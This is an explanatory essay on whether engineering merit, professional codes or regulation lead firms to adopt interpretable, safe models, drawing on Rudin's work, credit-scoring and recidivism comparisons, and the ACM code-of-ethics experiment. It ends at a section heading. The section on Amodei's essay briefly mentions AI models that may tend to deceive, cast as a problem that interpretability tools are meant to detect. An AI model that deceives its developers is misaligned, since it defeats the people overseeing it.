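# Do professional norms or regulation lead engineers to adopt interpretable and safe designs?

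## What the dispute is about and what counts as evidence

Software now helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. The engineers who build it can often choose a design that people can read and check over one that they can't, or a design that rules out certain failures over one that relies on somebody to catch them later. Researchers disagree about what leads engineers to the safer choice. Some expect engineers to adopt good designs on their merits, while others emphasize professional standards, the law, or what employers reward.

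A lender's team might have to build a model to estimate which applicants will fail to repay. The team could use a scorecard, which assigns points to a short list of facts about the applicant and adds them up to give the risk. Or it could train a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) points out that with boosted trees, the lender has no scorecard-style table of coefficients to give a regulator.

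The trees may well predict better, though. The same paper cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers by Lessmann and colleagues, who found consistent gains of 3 to 5 AUC points for ensembles, which are models that combine many smaller ones. AUC is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) treats the advantage of boosted trees over the simpler, standard method of logistic regression as well established. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) disputes that such gaps are typical once analysts have prepared the data well, and she wants readable models wherever the stakes are high. Researchers therefore disagree about how much accuracy the lender's team would lose by choosing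 a readable model.

### Interpretable models, safe designs, norms and regulation

An interpretable model is limited in form so that people can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin warns that no all-purpose definition exists, because what counts as readable depends on the field. For tables of data, a common test is sparsity, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. One of her examples is a scoring system that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. An algorithm chose its five terms and their points, but anyone can check the total by hand. The system adds a point for two or more prior arrests, for example, and subtracts one for being 40 or older at release. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

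A black box is a model that people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. People could follow a model like that once it was published, but the lender's trees would have to be redesigned.

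A post-hoc explanation is a separate account, made after training, of what a black box appears to do. The popular tools LIME and SHAP, for instance, divide up the credit for one prediction among the applicant's characteristics, so that the lender can write "refused mainly because of high card balances". Because the account is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model. It can also wobble: *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites work on credit scoring in which explanations grew less stable as the two classes became more unequal in size, which is awkward in lending, where defaulters are usually a small minority. The important point for what follows is that a lender who adds a post-hoc explanation has not changed the design. (There are routes in between. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* proposes training the black box first, using it to pick out the 10 or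 20 most useful characteristics, and then fitting a readable model to those. That does change the design, because the readable model is the one in use at the end.)

A safe design removes or limits a class of failure by how it is built, without relying on later inspection or repair. If the lender constrains its model so that an extra missed payment can never improve an applicant's score, nobody has to test for that error. Some designs are both safe and interpretable, but a scorecard that anyone can read may still contain a bad rule, and a model with the missed-payment constraint may still be too complicated to follow.

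A professional norm is a standard of good practice, written or unwritten, that engineers hold one another to without the force of law. Regulation means binding public rules, including duties to disclose or to submit to an audit, that are backed by penalties. A legislature can turn a norm into regulation by making it compulsory. An employer's own policy is neither a norm nor regulation, even when it uses terms from both.

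### Four answers and three pressures

There are four main explanations for what gets the scorecard, or any safer design, into use. The engineering-merit view is that engineers adopt it once someone has shown them that it works as well or better. The professional view is that they adopt what their teachers, colleagues and professional bodies treat as competent work. The legal view is that firms adopt it when the law makes the alternative expensive. The incentives view is that the employer's revenue, deadlines and promotions determine whether it is adopted, largely regardless of what the engineers believe.

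Sociologists have argued about a general form of this question for forty years. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, and named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the state and anyone else an organisation depends on. Normative pressure comes from the professions, through shared university training and professional networks. Mimetic pressure leads managers who are unsure what works to copy somebody who seems to know.

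One of their cases was WNET, a public television station in New York. In Harrison's (2024) retelling in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the station relied on government money that the Reagan administration had cut sharply, so it had good reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

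The pressures match the four answers only roughly. Coercive pressure fits the legal view but extends beyond law, since a large customer can also exert it by insisting on an auditable model. For this reason, *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) counts procurement rules as coercive pressure alongside the EU's data protection regulation. Normative pressure fits the professional view closely. Mimetic pressure is closest to employers' incentives, because a manager who cannot tell which design is better can avoid blame by buying what the market leader bought. Imitation can lead to black-box designs as easily as to interpretable ones. *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (2025), which is about accounting, describes how a legal demand for traceability may conflict with the urge to copy industry leaders' opaque but efficient audit tools.

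Engineering merit is not one of the three pressures. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture looking back on the article, Powell (2023) summarises the theory as saying that fierce competition that selects hard on performance makes organisations in the same niche alike even without the three pressures, which matter where competition does not have this effect. The merit view therefore holds only if somebody in the market selects for the quality in question. Borrowers comparing interest rates, for example, cannot select for interpretability, because they do not know whether a scorecard or a thousand decision trees produced the offer.

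DiMaggio and Powell did not test their hypotheses in their 1983 article, according to AcaWiki's summary, *The iron cage revisited*. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, pooled 51 later studies that did. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation between pressure and similarity was .07 for coercive pressure, .09 for mimetic and .10 for normative. Even the largest accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The effects varied considerably between studies, and were weaker for private organisations than for public ones and weaker in the United States than elsewhere. This matters because the dispute is largely about private firms, many of them American. In the published version, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)*, Heugens and Lander (2009) call the influence of social structure "weak".

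None of this refutes the professional or the legal view, because an industry can become uniform without becoming safer, for instance if every firm adopts the same black box. But it is a reason not to assume that a norm or rule changes firms' behavior much just because it exists.

### A simple adoption condition

It helps to put the four answers on one scale. The following inequality is an illustration and not a result from the literature. A firm adopts the safer design when

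B + R + pF > C

where B is the engineering benefit to the firm (quicker debugging, fewer failures), R is the value of the professional and public standing that the design brings, p is the chance of a penalty for doing without it, F is the size of that penalty, and C is the cost of the safer design, including any accuracy the firm gives up. The terms have a rough counterpart in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a formal model of when organisations replace workers with AI, which ties coercive pressure to compliance risk and normative pressure to reputational risk.

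In this invented example, the scorecard costs the lender $200,000 more than the trees (C). It saves $120,000 in maintenance and errors (B) and is worth $30,000 in standing (R). The fine is $2,000,000 (F).

| Chance of a penalty (p) | pF | B + R + pF | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 170,000 | 200,000 | Decline |
| 5% | 100,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 | Adopt |

The tipping point is p = 2.5%, where the expected fine equals the missing 50,000. If the regulator could not raise p above 1%, the fine would have to exceed 5,000,000 to have the same effect.

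The merit view amounts to a claim that B is larger, or C smaller, than firms think. If B were 210,000, this lender would choose the scorecard even without a norm or law. The professional view concerns R, and the legal view concerns pF. The incentives view concerns whose gains and losses the firm counts, and it adds no new term. The inequality leaves out the harm to a borrower whom the model wrongly refuses, unless the lender loses business, gets bad publicity or is fined as a result.

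R is probably not zero. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, whose work DiMaggio and Powell built on, argued that organisations gain legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival by adopting the structures that their surroundings expect. In their 2007 working paper, Heugens and Lander found an average correlation of .23 between conforming and benefits to the organisation. The link was clearer for reputation than for harder measures such as stock market value, although the 2009 version reports gains of both kinds.

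These quantities also affect one another. A norm can raise p, because once most engineers regard a design as normal prudence, a court may treat its absence as negligence. A law may lower C by creating a market for better tools. If the law accepts a post-hoc explanation in place of a readable model, the lender can avoid pF without paying C, which is one form of what scholars call symbolic compliance.

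The inequality treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the engineer who prefers the scorecard may have no say over the budget, and the manager who controls it may be accountable only for the launch date. It also assumes that someone knows B and C. Rudin observes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. In such a firm nobody can estimate B or C, so the team would choose the trees without weighing either.

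### What counts as evidence

Studies of this question measure four different things, which are easy to confuse. The weakest evidence is what people say, as when the lender's engineers tell an interviewer that they care about readable models. Documents such as policies, checklists and impact assessments are stronger evidence. A change in the design is stronger still, as when the lender stops using the trees and starts deciding applications with the scorecard. The strongest evidence is a reduction in harm, such as fewer wrongful refusals among applicants who would have repaid. Improvement at one level doesn't guarantee improvement at the next. A firm can write an excellent policy without changing the model it covers, and a readable model can treat borrowers just as badly as the one it replaced.

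Most of the direct research on industry is at the lower two levels. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of responsible AI work, meaning work inside companies on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at their jobs, and two ran controlled experiments. Around 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, and nine included anyone from Asia.

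The review finds that awareness has grown, the work has become more professional and routine, and firms use more toolkits and guidelines, while training and organisational support still lag. This is good evidence about awareness and procedure but thin evidence about design, partly because the review included only research that engaged practitioners. A study that inspected products without talking to anyone who built them would not have qualified. People also have reasons to exaggerate their conscientiousness to interviewers.

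Even when designs have changed, it is hard to establish why. Imagine that a law on automated lending takes effect and that over the next three years the share of lenders using readable models rises from 40% to 60%. The law may have caused the rise, but better software may also have made such models cheaper to build, or a few prominent lenders may have switched for their own reasons and the rest copied them. The legislature may also have written into law what the industry was already moving towards. This last possibility is a serious one in lending, since the industry valued compact scorecards long before anyone proposed a law about AI.

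The natural remedy is a comparison group. If lenders not covered by the law went from 40% to 55% in the same period, the law looks responsible for about 5 points of the rise, not 20. Even this comparison can mislead, in either direction. Lenders outside the law may copy those it covers, which hides part of its effect. Firms may also act before a law arrives. Deng and colleagues point to the signalling power of expected regulation, and a researcher who measures only from the day the law takes effect will miss any changes that expectation had already caused.

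Studies that compare organisations at a single moment are even weaker evidence. In Heugens and Lander's pooled data, these studies reported larger effects of outside pressure than studies that followed organisations over time. A survey showing that regulated lenders use more scorecards than unregulated ones should therefore carry less weight, at least until someone has checked what the same lenders used before the rules came in.

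## The argument that engineers adopt interpretable models on their merits

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that an engineer who cares only about good predictions should often choose an interpretable model. She thinks firms wrongly expect such models to be less accurate, and overlook how much easier it is to correct a model that people can understand.

### How a readable model can end up more accurate

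Rudin argues that on data with meaningful columns, such as ages, balances and counts of missed payments, boosted trees and neural networks often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. People who can follow a model also notice when it has learned an absurd rule, which is often a sign of an error in the data. They can then correct the data and train again. After a few rounds, the interpretable model may be more accurate than a black box trained on the original data.

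Rudin traces her interest in readable models to a project that predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text trouble tickets, accounting data on cables from as far back as the 1890s, and results from a new programme of manhole inspections. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made significant improvements by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, because they found mistakes in the dataset and false assumptions about how the records were created. The most accurate models they found were sparse.

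This is a single project, described by someone who worked on it. Rudin's article doesn't give the size of the later gain or describe a second team working through the same records with a black-box model. Somebody who knew the grid well might have caught the same errors just by reading the data. The project is good evidence that going back to the data helps, but weaker evidence that you need an interpretable model to do it.

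Rudin thinks engineers don't already use interpretable models, despite their merits, because most have never learned how. Researchers now train in deep learning, and the standard toolkits offer little for building interpretable models. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, add that most university courses teach no interpretable method newer than two decision-tree algorithms from the 1980s and 1990s, which perform worse than modern methods. Publishing makes this worse because reviewers often reject papers that report small differences between algorithms, so authors pick datasets on which their own method does well and tune the competing methods carelessly. Rudin also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain but has no units and no data behind it.

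In 2018 FICO, the main US credit-scoring company, ran a loan-default prediction contest with Google and several universities. The organisers didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible, so they told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model anyway and won a prize.

An engineer might reply that a post-hoc explanation gives the same insight without losing accuracy. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that many practitioners preferred this route. Rudin objects that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the model. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance which ones. It can also match the outputs but get the reasons wrong. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the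 secret risk score that US courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

### COMPAS against three rules

Rudin's best-known comparison also involves COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced a rival model from data on Broward County, Florida. Its only rules are to predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and to predict no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, this model and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions, false positives and false negatives.

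By Rudin's count, COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, which people type in by hand. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With only three entries (age, sex and prior offences), about 3% of forms would. Two people with identical histories could get different bail decisions because of a typo, and a test on clean data wouldn't reveal this.

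The calculation is right for forms, but a typo changes a score only if the score uses that answer. If the risk score used only 20 of the answers, about 18% of scores would have a typo in their inputs. Many of those typos would be too small to change a decision.

A bigger problem with using COMPAS as the benchmark is that, as Rudin points out, experts designed it by hand, without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Matching COMPAS therefore doesn't show that a three-rule model can match the best black box anyone could train. For that claim, Rudin relies on other recidivism studies, which found standard and interpretable machine-learning methods about equally accurate.

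Rudin wrote in 2018 that the evidence had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary models. Courts went on buying an expensive secret model even though a free one that anyone could check had matched it. Courts may be unusual customers, though. Programmers have more say over their own tools, so the spread of memory-safe languages is a better test of whether merit alone leads to adoption.

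### Why an accurate simple model might exist

CORELS chooses its rules by minimising

training error + λ × model size

where training error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, model size is the number of rules, and λ (lambda) is the price of each rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. In this invented example, a list of ten rules makes slightly fewer mistakes than a list of three.

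| Model | Training error | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rules | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.346 |
| 10 rules | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The three-rule list scores better under the higher penalty, and the ten-rule list scores better under the lower one. Whoever sets the penalty, λ, decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model. Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking each one, and it solved the Broward problem in under a minute.

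An algorithm can find an accurate short model only if one exists. Rudin expects one to exist because of the Rashomon set, which consists of all the models that fit the data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the set as all models whose training error is no more than θ (theta) above that of the best model. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set includes every model with an error of 31% or less.

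On FICO's loan data, boosted trees and logistic regression predicted about equally well but differed in which variables they relied on. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column at a time, the boosted trees' prediction loss rose most, by 18%, for the column containing an outside estimate of the applicant's risk. Scrambling that column raised logistic regression's loss by only 2%. Logistic regression depended much more on how much of their revolving credit applicants were using.

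A large and varied set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Rudin and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that every complicated model has a simple counterpart that makes nearly the same predictions, because shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones. If that is true and the good models are spread widely, each region of the set contains a simple one. On the FICO data, they found a single decision tree with seven end points that was right about 72% of the time, roughly as often as boosted trees or a neural network.

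Noise in the data makes it more likely that people can find an accurate model they can read. Among ten loan applicants with nearly identical records, three might default because of a lost job or an illness that the data don't record. A complicated model can usually find an irrelevant detail that picks out those three, but that detail won't help predict which of the next ten will default. Semenova and colleagues trace the consequences of noise in four steps. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another. Performance on the training data then becomes a poorer guide to performance on new cases. Analysts who test on held-back data notice this and switch to a simpler type of model. Within that type, a larger share of the possible models is nearly as accurate as the best one, which makes it easier to find one that people can read.

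The paper proves parts of this for particular kinds of noise and model, and supports the last step with experiments on 19 datasets. It also reports that the best depth for a decision tree fell when noise was added to real data, as predicted.

The theory also accounts for why a black box is harder to explain than to replace. A fixed model is a complicated function without any noise, so a simple model can't copy it exactly. But because real outcomes are noisy, a simple model fitted directly to them may predict them just as accurately as the black box does.

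The argument has limits. In the formula behind it, the possible gap between training error and true error shrinks as the number of cases grows, so a bank with ten million past loans can use a more complicated model than a credit union with ten thousand. Whether two models perform "about equally well" also depends on who is using them. A difference of one percentage point may not matter to a researcher, but for a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year it means 1,000 more wrong decisions.

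### What recent comparisons find

Rudin doesn't claim that simple models win everywhere. Rudin, in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a written statement for the US Senate, accepts that computer vision, speech recognition and language generation benefit from very complex models. She separates raw data, such as pixels and sound, from tabular data, which would fit in a spreadsheet. Her claim of equal accuracy is mainly about tables with uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. (She does think that some neural networks for images can be readable too. One of them identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of typical birds.)

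Comparisons of interpretable and black-box models give conflicting results even on tabular data. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues report an AUC of 80.6 for an interpretable model that adds up several small risk scores, 78.9 for boosted trees, and 79.9 for the best black box they tried. These differences are smaller than the variation between test samples, so it is fair to call the result a tie. Rudin's own group built the interpretable model and presumably put more effort into it than into the others.

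A larger and more independent test comes from medicine. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. Their interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic so that a person can inspect each one (*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, 2025).

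The explainable boosting machine scored 84.3 and the best black box scored 84.4. All ten models scored within half a point of one another. Removing two columns, a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's score by about five points, so the choice of columns affected the score about ten times as much as the choice of model. Both the diagnosis and the scan are likely consequences of being ill, so a screening tool that relied on them would look far better than it was.

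This fits the first step of Rudin's argument very well. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the researchers sorted the columns by risk before fitting any model. They knew what the columns meant, so they spotted the problem without a readable model.

Readability helped somewhat more with fairness. At the chosen cut-off, the interpretable model caught 75.4% of heart attacks among women and 89.0% among men. The researchers could see how it combined sex with age, general health and smoking. They edited those parts of the model and adjusted the baseline for each sex, which reduced the average gap from 13 points to one. However, separate cut-offs for men and women worked about equally well, and also worked for boosted trees.

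*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a counterexample, in which a black box reached an AUC of 91.7 and an interpretable model fitted to the same outcomes reached 90.0. The paper then turns explanations into predictors and measures how much worse they perform than the black box. The loss was small, so the paper concludes that a firm can keep the black box and still learn most of what the interpretable model would have shown. This may satisfy many engineers in practice, but it doesn't fully answer Rudin, because an explanation that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the applicant who asks why the bank refused her.

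| Comparison | Interpretable model (AUC) | Best black box (AUC) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults, Rudin and colleagues | 80.6 | 79.9 | +0.7 |
| Heart attacks, Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 84.3 | 84.4 | −0.1 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | 90.0 | 91.7 | −1.7 |

Interpretable models do less well on broader benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a method gains points by beating others. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the benchmark's curators chose its 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world tables. With full tuning and several versions of each model combined, the explainable boosting machine scored 1,292 and LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program, scored 1,532. By the usual Elo formula, this 240-point gap means LightGBM would win about four in five comparisons between the two.

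With default settings the two scored about the same, at 1,202 and 1,206, so LightGBM's advantage came from tuning. But CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, scored 1,432 with its defaults. An engineer with no time for tuning would get better results from it than from a carefully tuned interpretable model. Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much, so many of these wins could be as small as the ones in the table above.

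Black boxes have also improved since Rudin first made her case. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on a vast number of tables, often artificial ones. It takes labelled rows from a new table as examples and predicts the rest without further training (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *TabAbax*). *TabTune* (2025) reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Prior Labs (2026), in *TabPFN-3.5*, reports that its newest model beat the best method of any other type on 96% of TabArena's test splits. Prior Labs sells access to its models, so its figures need independent checking.

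These gains may not carry over to lending. Lenders use the behavior of past applicants to predict that of future ones, and Prior Labs concedes that older kinds of neural network still did best when the test cases came later in time than the training cases (although those datasets also tended to be larger). In the heart study, the strongest foundation model beat the explainable boosting machine by 0.1 points, but it took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, compared with a tenth of a second for the explainable boosting machine.

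The noise theory would explain much of this pattern. Heart attacks and loan defaults depend on many factors that the data leave out, so a complicated model can find little that a simple one misses. A general benchmark includes more predictable problems, where complex models do better. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because lending studies have reached different results. Lessmann and colleagues found a consistent advantage for ensembles, while ensembles had no advantage on the FICO data. FICO had already condensed its records into 23 meaningful characteristics, and a lender with messier data might see a larger gap between simple and complex models.

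Rudin would add that all of these tests use fixed datasets, so they leave out the rounds of correction in which she expects interpretable models to outperform black boxes. The objection is fair, but it also means the most distinctive part of her argument has the least evidence. A proper test would give two teams the same messy records and the same number of weeks, and let only one team use black-box models.

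### What engineers do with explanations

The merit view also assumes that engineers want to see how their models work, and they do seem to. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed people at organisations that used explanation methods. Most uses served the organisation's own machine-learning engineers, who wanted to debug their models, and few served the people the models were used to assess. The study is six years old, but it supports Rudin's view that seeing inside a model has engineering value.

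This evidence supports Rudin less on what engineers do, because those who had found a use for readability met it with post-hoc explanations of black boxes. Such explanations can work. Rudin describes researchers whose neural network for reading X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared in the images and identified the type of machine. She says an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but allows that a post-hoc explanation would have too. The researchers did discover it in a black box.

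Interpretable models may not be much easier to understand in practice, either. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of real policy settings that found interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. It also describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which black boxes were more accurate than interpretable models, but by a limited margin.

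Building a readable model also takes more work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, they found no stable ranking of the methods and no reliable way to tell in advance which would do best. Methods that search for the shortest possible model took much longer to train. The lender's team would have to try several methods, and its manager would have to pay for the time.

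Users who must answer for a model's results can lead engineers to choose an interpretable one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin wrote with colleagues, observes that it is hard to persuade anyone to use a machine-learning model in practice, and that interpretability is a key factor. In her Senate statement, Rudin gives the example of 2HELPS2B, a points system that estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Her group built it with neurologists, and she says that hospitals could adopt it only because people can understand it. A neurologist who has to defend a treatment decision has a strong reason to prefer a score she can check, but a lender whose customers never see the model has much less reason to do so.

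### The argument for large models

Rudin exempts large language models, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument for them in an April 2025 essay, "The Urgency of Interpretability". He argued that developers do not understand how their own models work, because training produces a model's inner workings without anyone designing them. He wanted researchers to develop something like a medical scan that could reveal a model's tendency to deceive or a weakness that an attacker could exploit. He aimed for such methods to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

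Much of Amodei's case for interpretability rests on its merits. He expected companies that could explain their models to gain customers in industries where explanations matter, and he urged competitors to invest for that reason. But he also wanted governments to help by adopting light rules that would require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead over China would give democracies time to spend on interpretability.

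Amodei and Rudin mean different things by interpretability. Rudin wants engineers to start by building models that people can follow, while Amodei wants better tools for examining existing black boxes. A company could do everything Amodei recommends without changing the form of its models, so his version is easier for firms to accept.

### Why merit may not be enough

Rudin herself sees an obstacle that better engineering can't remove. A company that sells predictions earns money because customers can't make the predictions themselves, and nobody would pay to license three short rules. She adds that a secret model is at risk of being copied if it is too simple, so its owner has a reason to make it complicated. The revenue lost from using an interpretable model is part of C in the adoption condition, and for a company like the maker of COMPAS it could outweigh any saving on maintenance.

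The people harmed by a bad prediction are often not the ones who profit from the model. Rudin notes that a prisoner might spend extra years in jail because of a mistyped answer, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. She compares this with the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

Rudin acknowledges that secrecy can also make useful inventions profitable. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality estimates from the company BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous. Rudin cites the case as evidence against black boxes, but she accepts that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been required to publish its models.

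Profit from secrecy is a smaller obstacle for a lender that builds a model for its own use, since it makes its money from loans. Even so, Rudin and colleagues say these companies often don't want to reveal a model that could help their competitors. Rudin is hopeful about most of the other difficulties, including the shortage of training and software, but she sees "no way of avoiding" the problem of profits from secrecy "other than through policy". She proposes two possible mandates for high-stakes decisions.

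## The argument for professional codes, licensing and shared standards

Rudin turns to policy because a company that profits from a secret model has no reason to give it up. Supporters of professional standards would start with the engineers instead. Surgeons and bridge designers don't decide for themselves on each job what counts as competent work, and on this view the people who build lending models shouldn't have to either.

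A profession can train its members. Rudin thinks engineers rarely build interpretable models mainly because nobody taught them how. If professional bodies expected every graduate to be able to build a good scorecard, the lender's team would at least know what it was giving up by choosing the trees. A profession can also give an engineer grounds to refuse. A manager will find it harder to overrule "no competent engineer would build this" than a personal preference, because the next engineer the manager asks should give the same answer. People who work with a technology every day can also write rules for it sooner and in more detail than a legislature can.

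When engineers at every competing firm share a norm, it raises R in the adoption condition, the standing that a safer design brings, and can also lower C. A lender that gives up half a point of accuracy loses less business if its rivals' engineers insist on doing the same.

Professions use several instruments, and some work better than others. A code of ethics describes how members should behave. A licence determines who may do the work. A technical standard sets requirements for the finished product. Engineers can also act collectively, for instance by signing a letter that presses their employers or a government for change.

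### What happens when developers read a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. The 26 years between the two revisions cover most of the history of the web, so professional bodies don't always update their rules faster than legislatures do. ACM intends the code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does.

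They first interviewed software researchers about ethical decisions they had made, but concluded that people might not remember such decisions or might not want to discuss them face to face. So they wrote short scenarios, based mostly on questions that programmers had posted to an online forum. They kept 11, favouring those on which a trial group had disagreed, because people don't need a code to answer easy questions. In one scenario, which resembled a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, a developer has to choose between downloading company data to a personal drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

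The participants were 63 software engineering students, who received extra course credit, and 105 professional developers. A survey company recruited the developers, who were in the United States and had at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. A randomly assigned group of 78 read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The other 90 read only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. For each vignette, participants then chose one of two actions or "unsure".

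McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded the students who had barely looked at the page with the code.

| Professionals who chose to | Shown the code (49) | Not shown the code (56) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at work rather than take data home | 84% | 84% |
| Write the test-evading software | 43% | 38% |
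| Take the second option on collecting user data | 59% | 46% |

(The published counts for the test-evading software don't say which option is which. But none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen story were willing to write it, and that fits only one reading of the students' counts.)

The experiment is a fair test of whether a page of principles changes developers' stated choices, and it found no sign of a large effect. It could easily have missed a moderate one. By a standard calculation, a comparison of 49 people with 56 has a good chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is at least around 25 percentage points, and correcting for 11 vignettes raises that threshold. On the user-data vignette, professionals who saw the code differed from those who didn't by 13 points, and students differed by 16 in the same direction. With so many vignettes, chance could produce a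 gap like this on one of them, but it could also be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. McNamara and colleagues accept that more participants might have changed the result.

Participants in the comparison group had just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to good behavior. It also measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what developers do when they have a deadline and a manager.

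Most importantly, McNamara and colleagues tested the effect of reading a code once, without the training, colleagues and penalties that are supposed to make it work. A doctor, by contrast, knows that her colleagues learned the same rules, that patients can complain, and that a board can end her career. Only 51 of the study's 105 professional developers were familiar with ACM beforehand, and 39 knew that it had a code. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) later described the study as arguing that the code had no impact on practitioners' work practices, which the experiment did not measure. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses it to support a much broader case against relying on ethics to govern AI.

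Research on other occupations is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people who had a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no significant effect. Their own experiment adapted one of those two, which used business students. They also cite work on employees who misuse computers, in which codes of conduct had little effect and a person's readiness to deny responsibility mattered more. Nobody appears to have repeated the ACM experiment directly, so arguments about codes and software still depend mostly on a single study with 168 participants.

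Stories about past scandals might work better. None of the 19 students in the study who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. In a short review of the study, Anandayuvaraj (2022) suggests that such stories could serve as lessons, but notes that the sample was small. Students who follow the news about corporate fraud may also have already disapproved of it more than their classmates did. Among the professionals, only one mentioned the scandal and 40% were willing to write the software, about twice the share of students. This is some evidence against relying on experience alone to teach judgement.

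Computing also lacks a single code to enforce. In *Ethical Standards for Information Systems Professionals*, Ribeiro and Varajão (2022) returned to a thirty-year-old proposal for a unified code and concluded that the field still needs one. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, concluded from the ACM experiment that simply having a code isn't enough (*Can a Code of Ethics Influence Ethical Decision Making In Software Engineering?*, 2019). Licensed engineers are subject to more than a code, since a state board can take away their licence.

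### Why few software engineers wanted a licence

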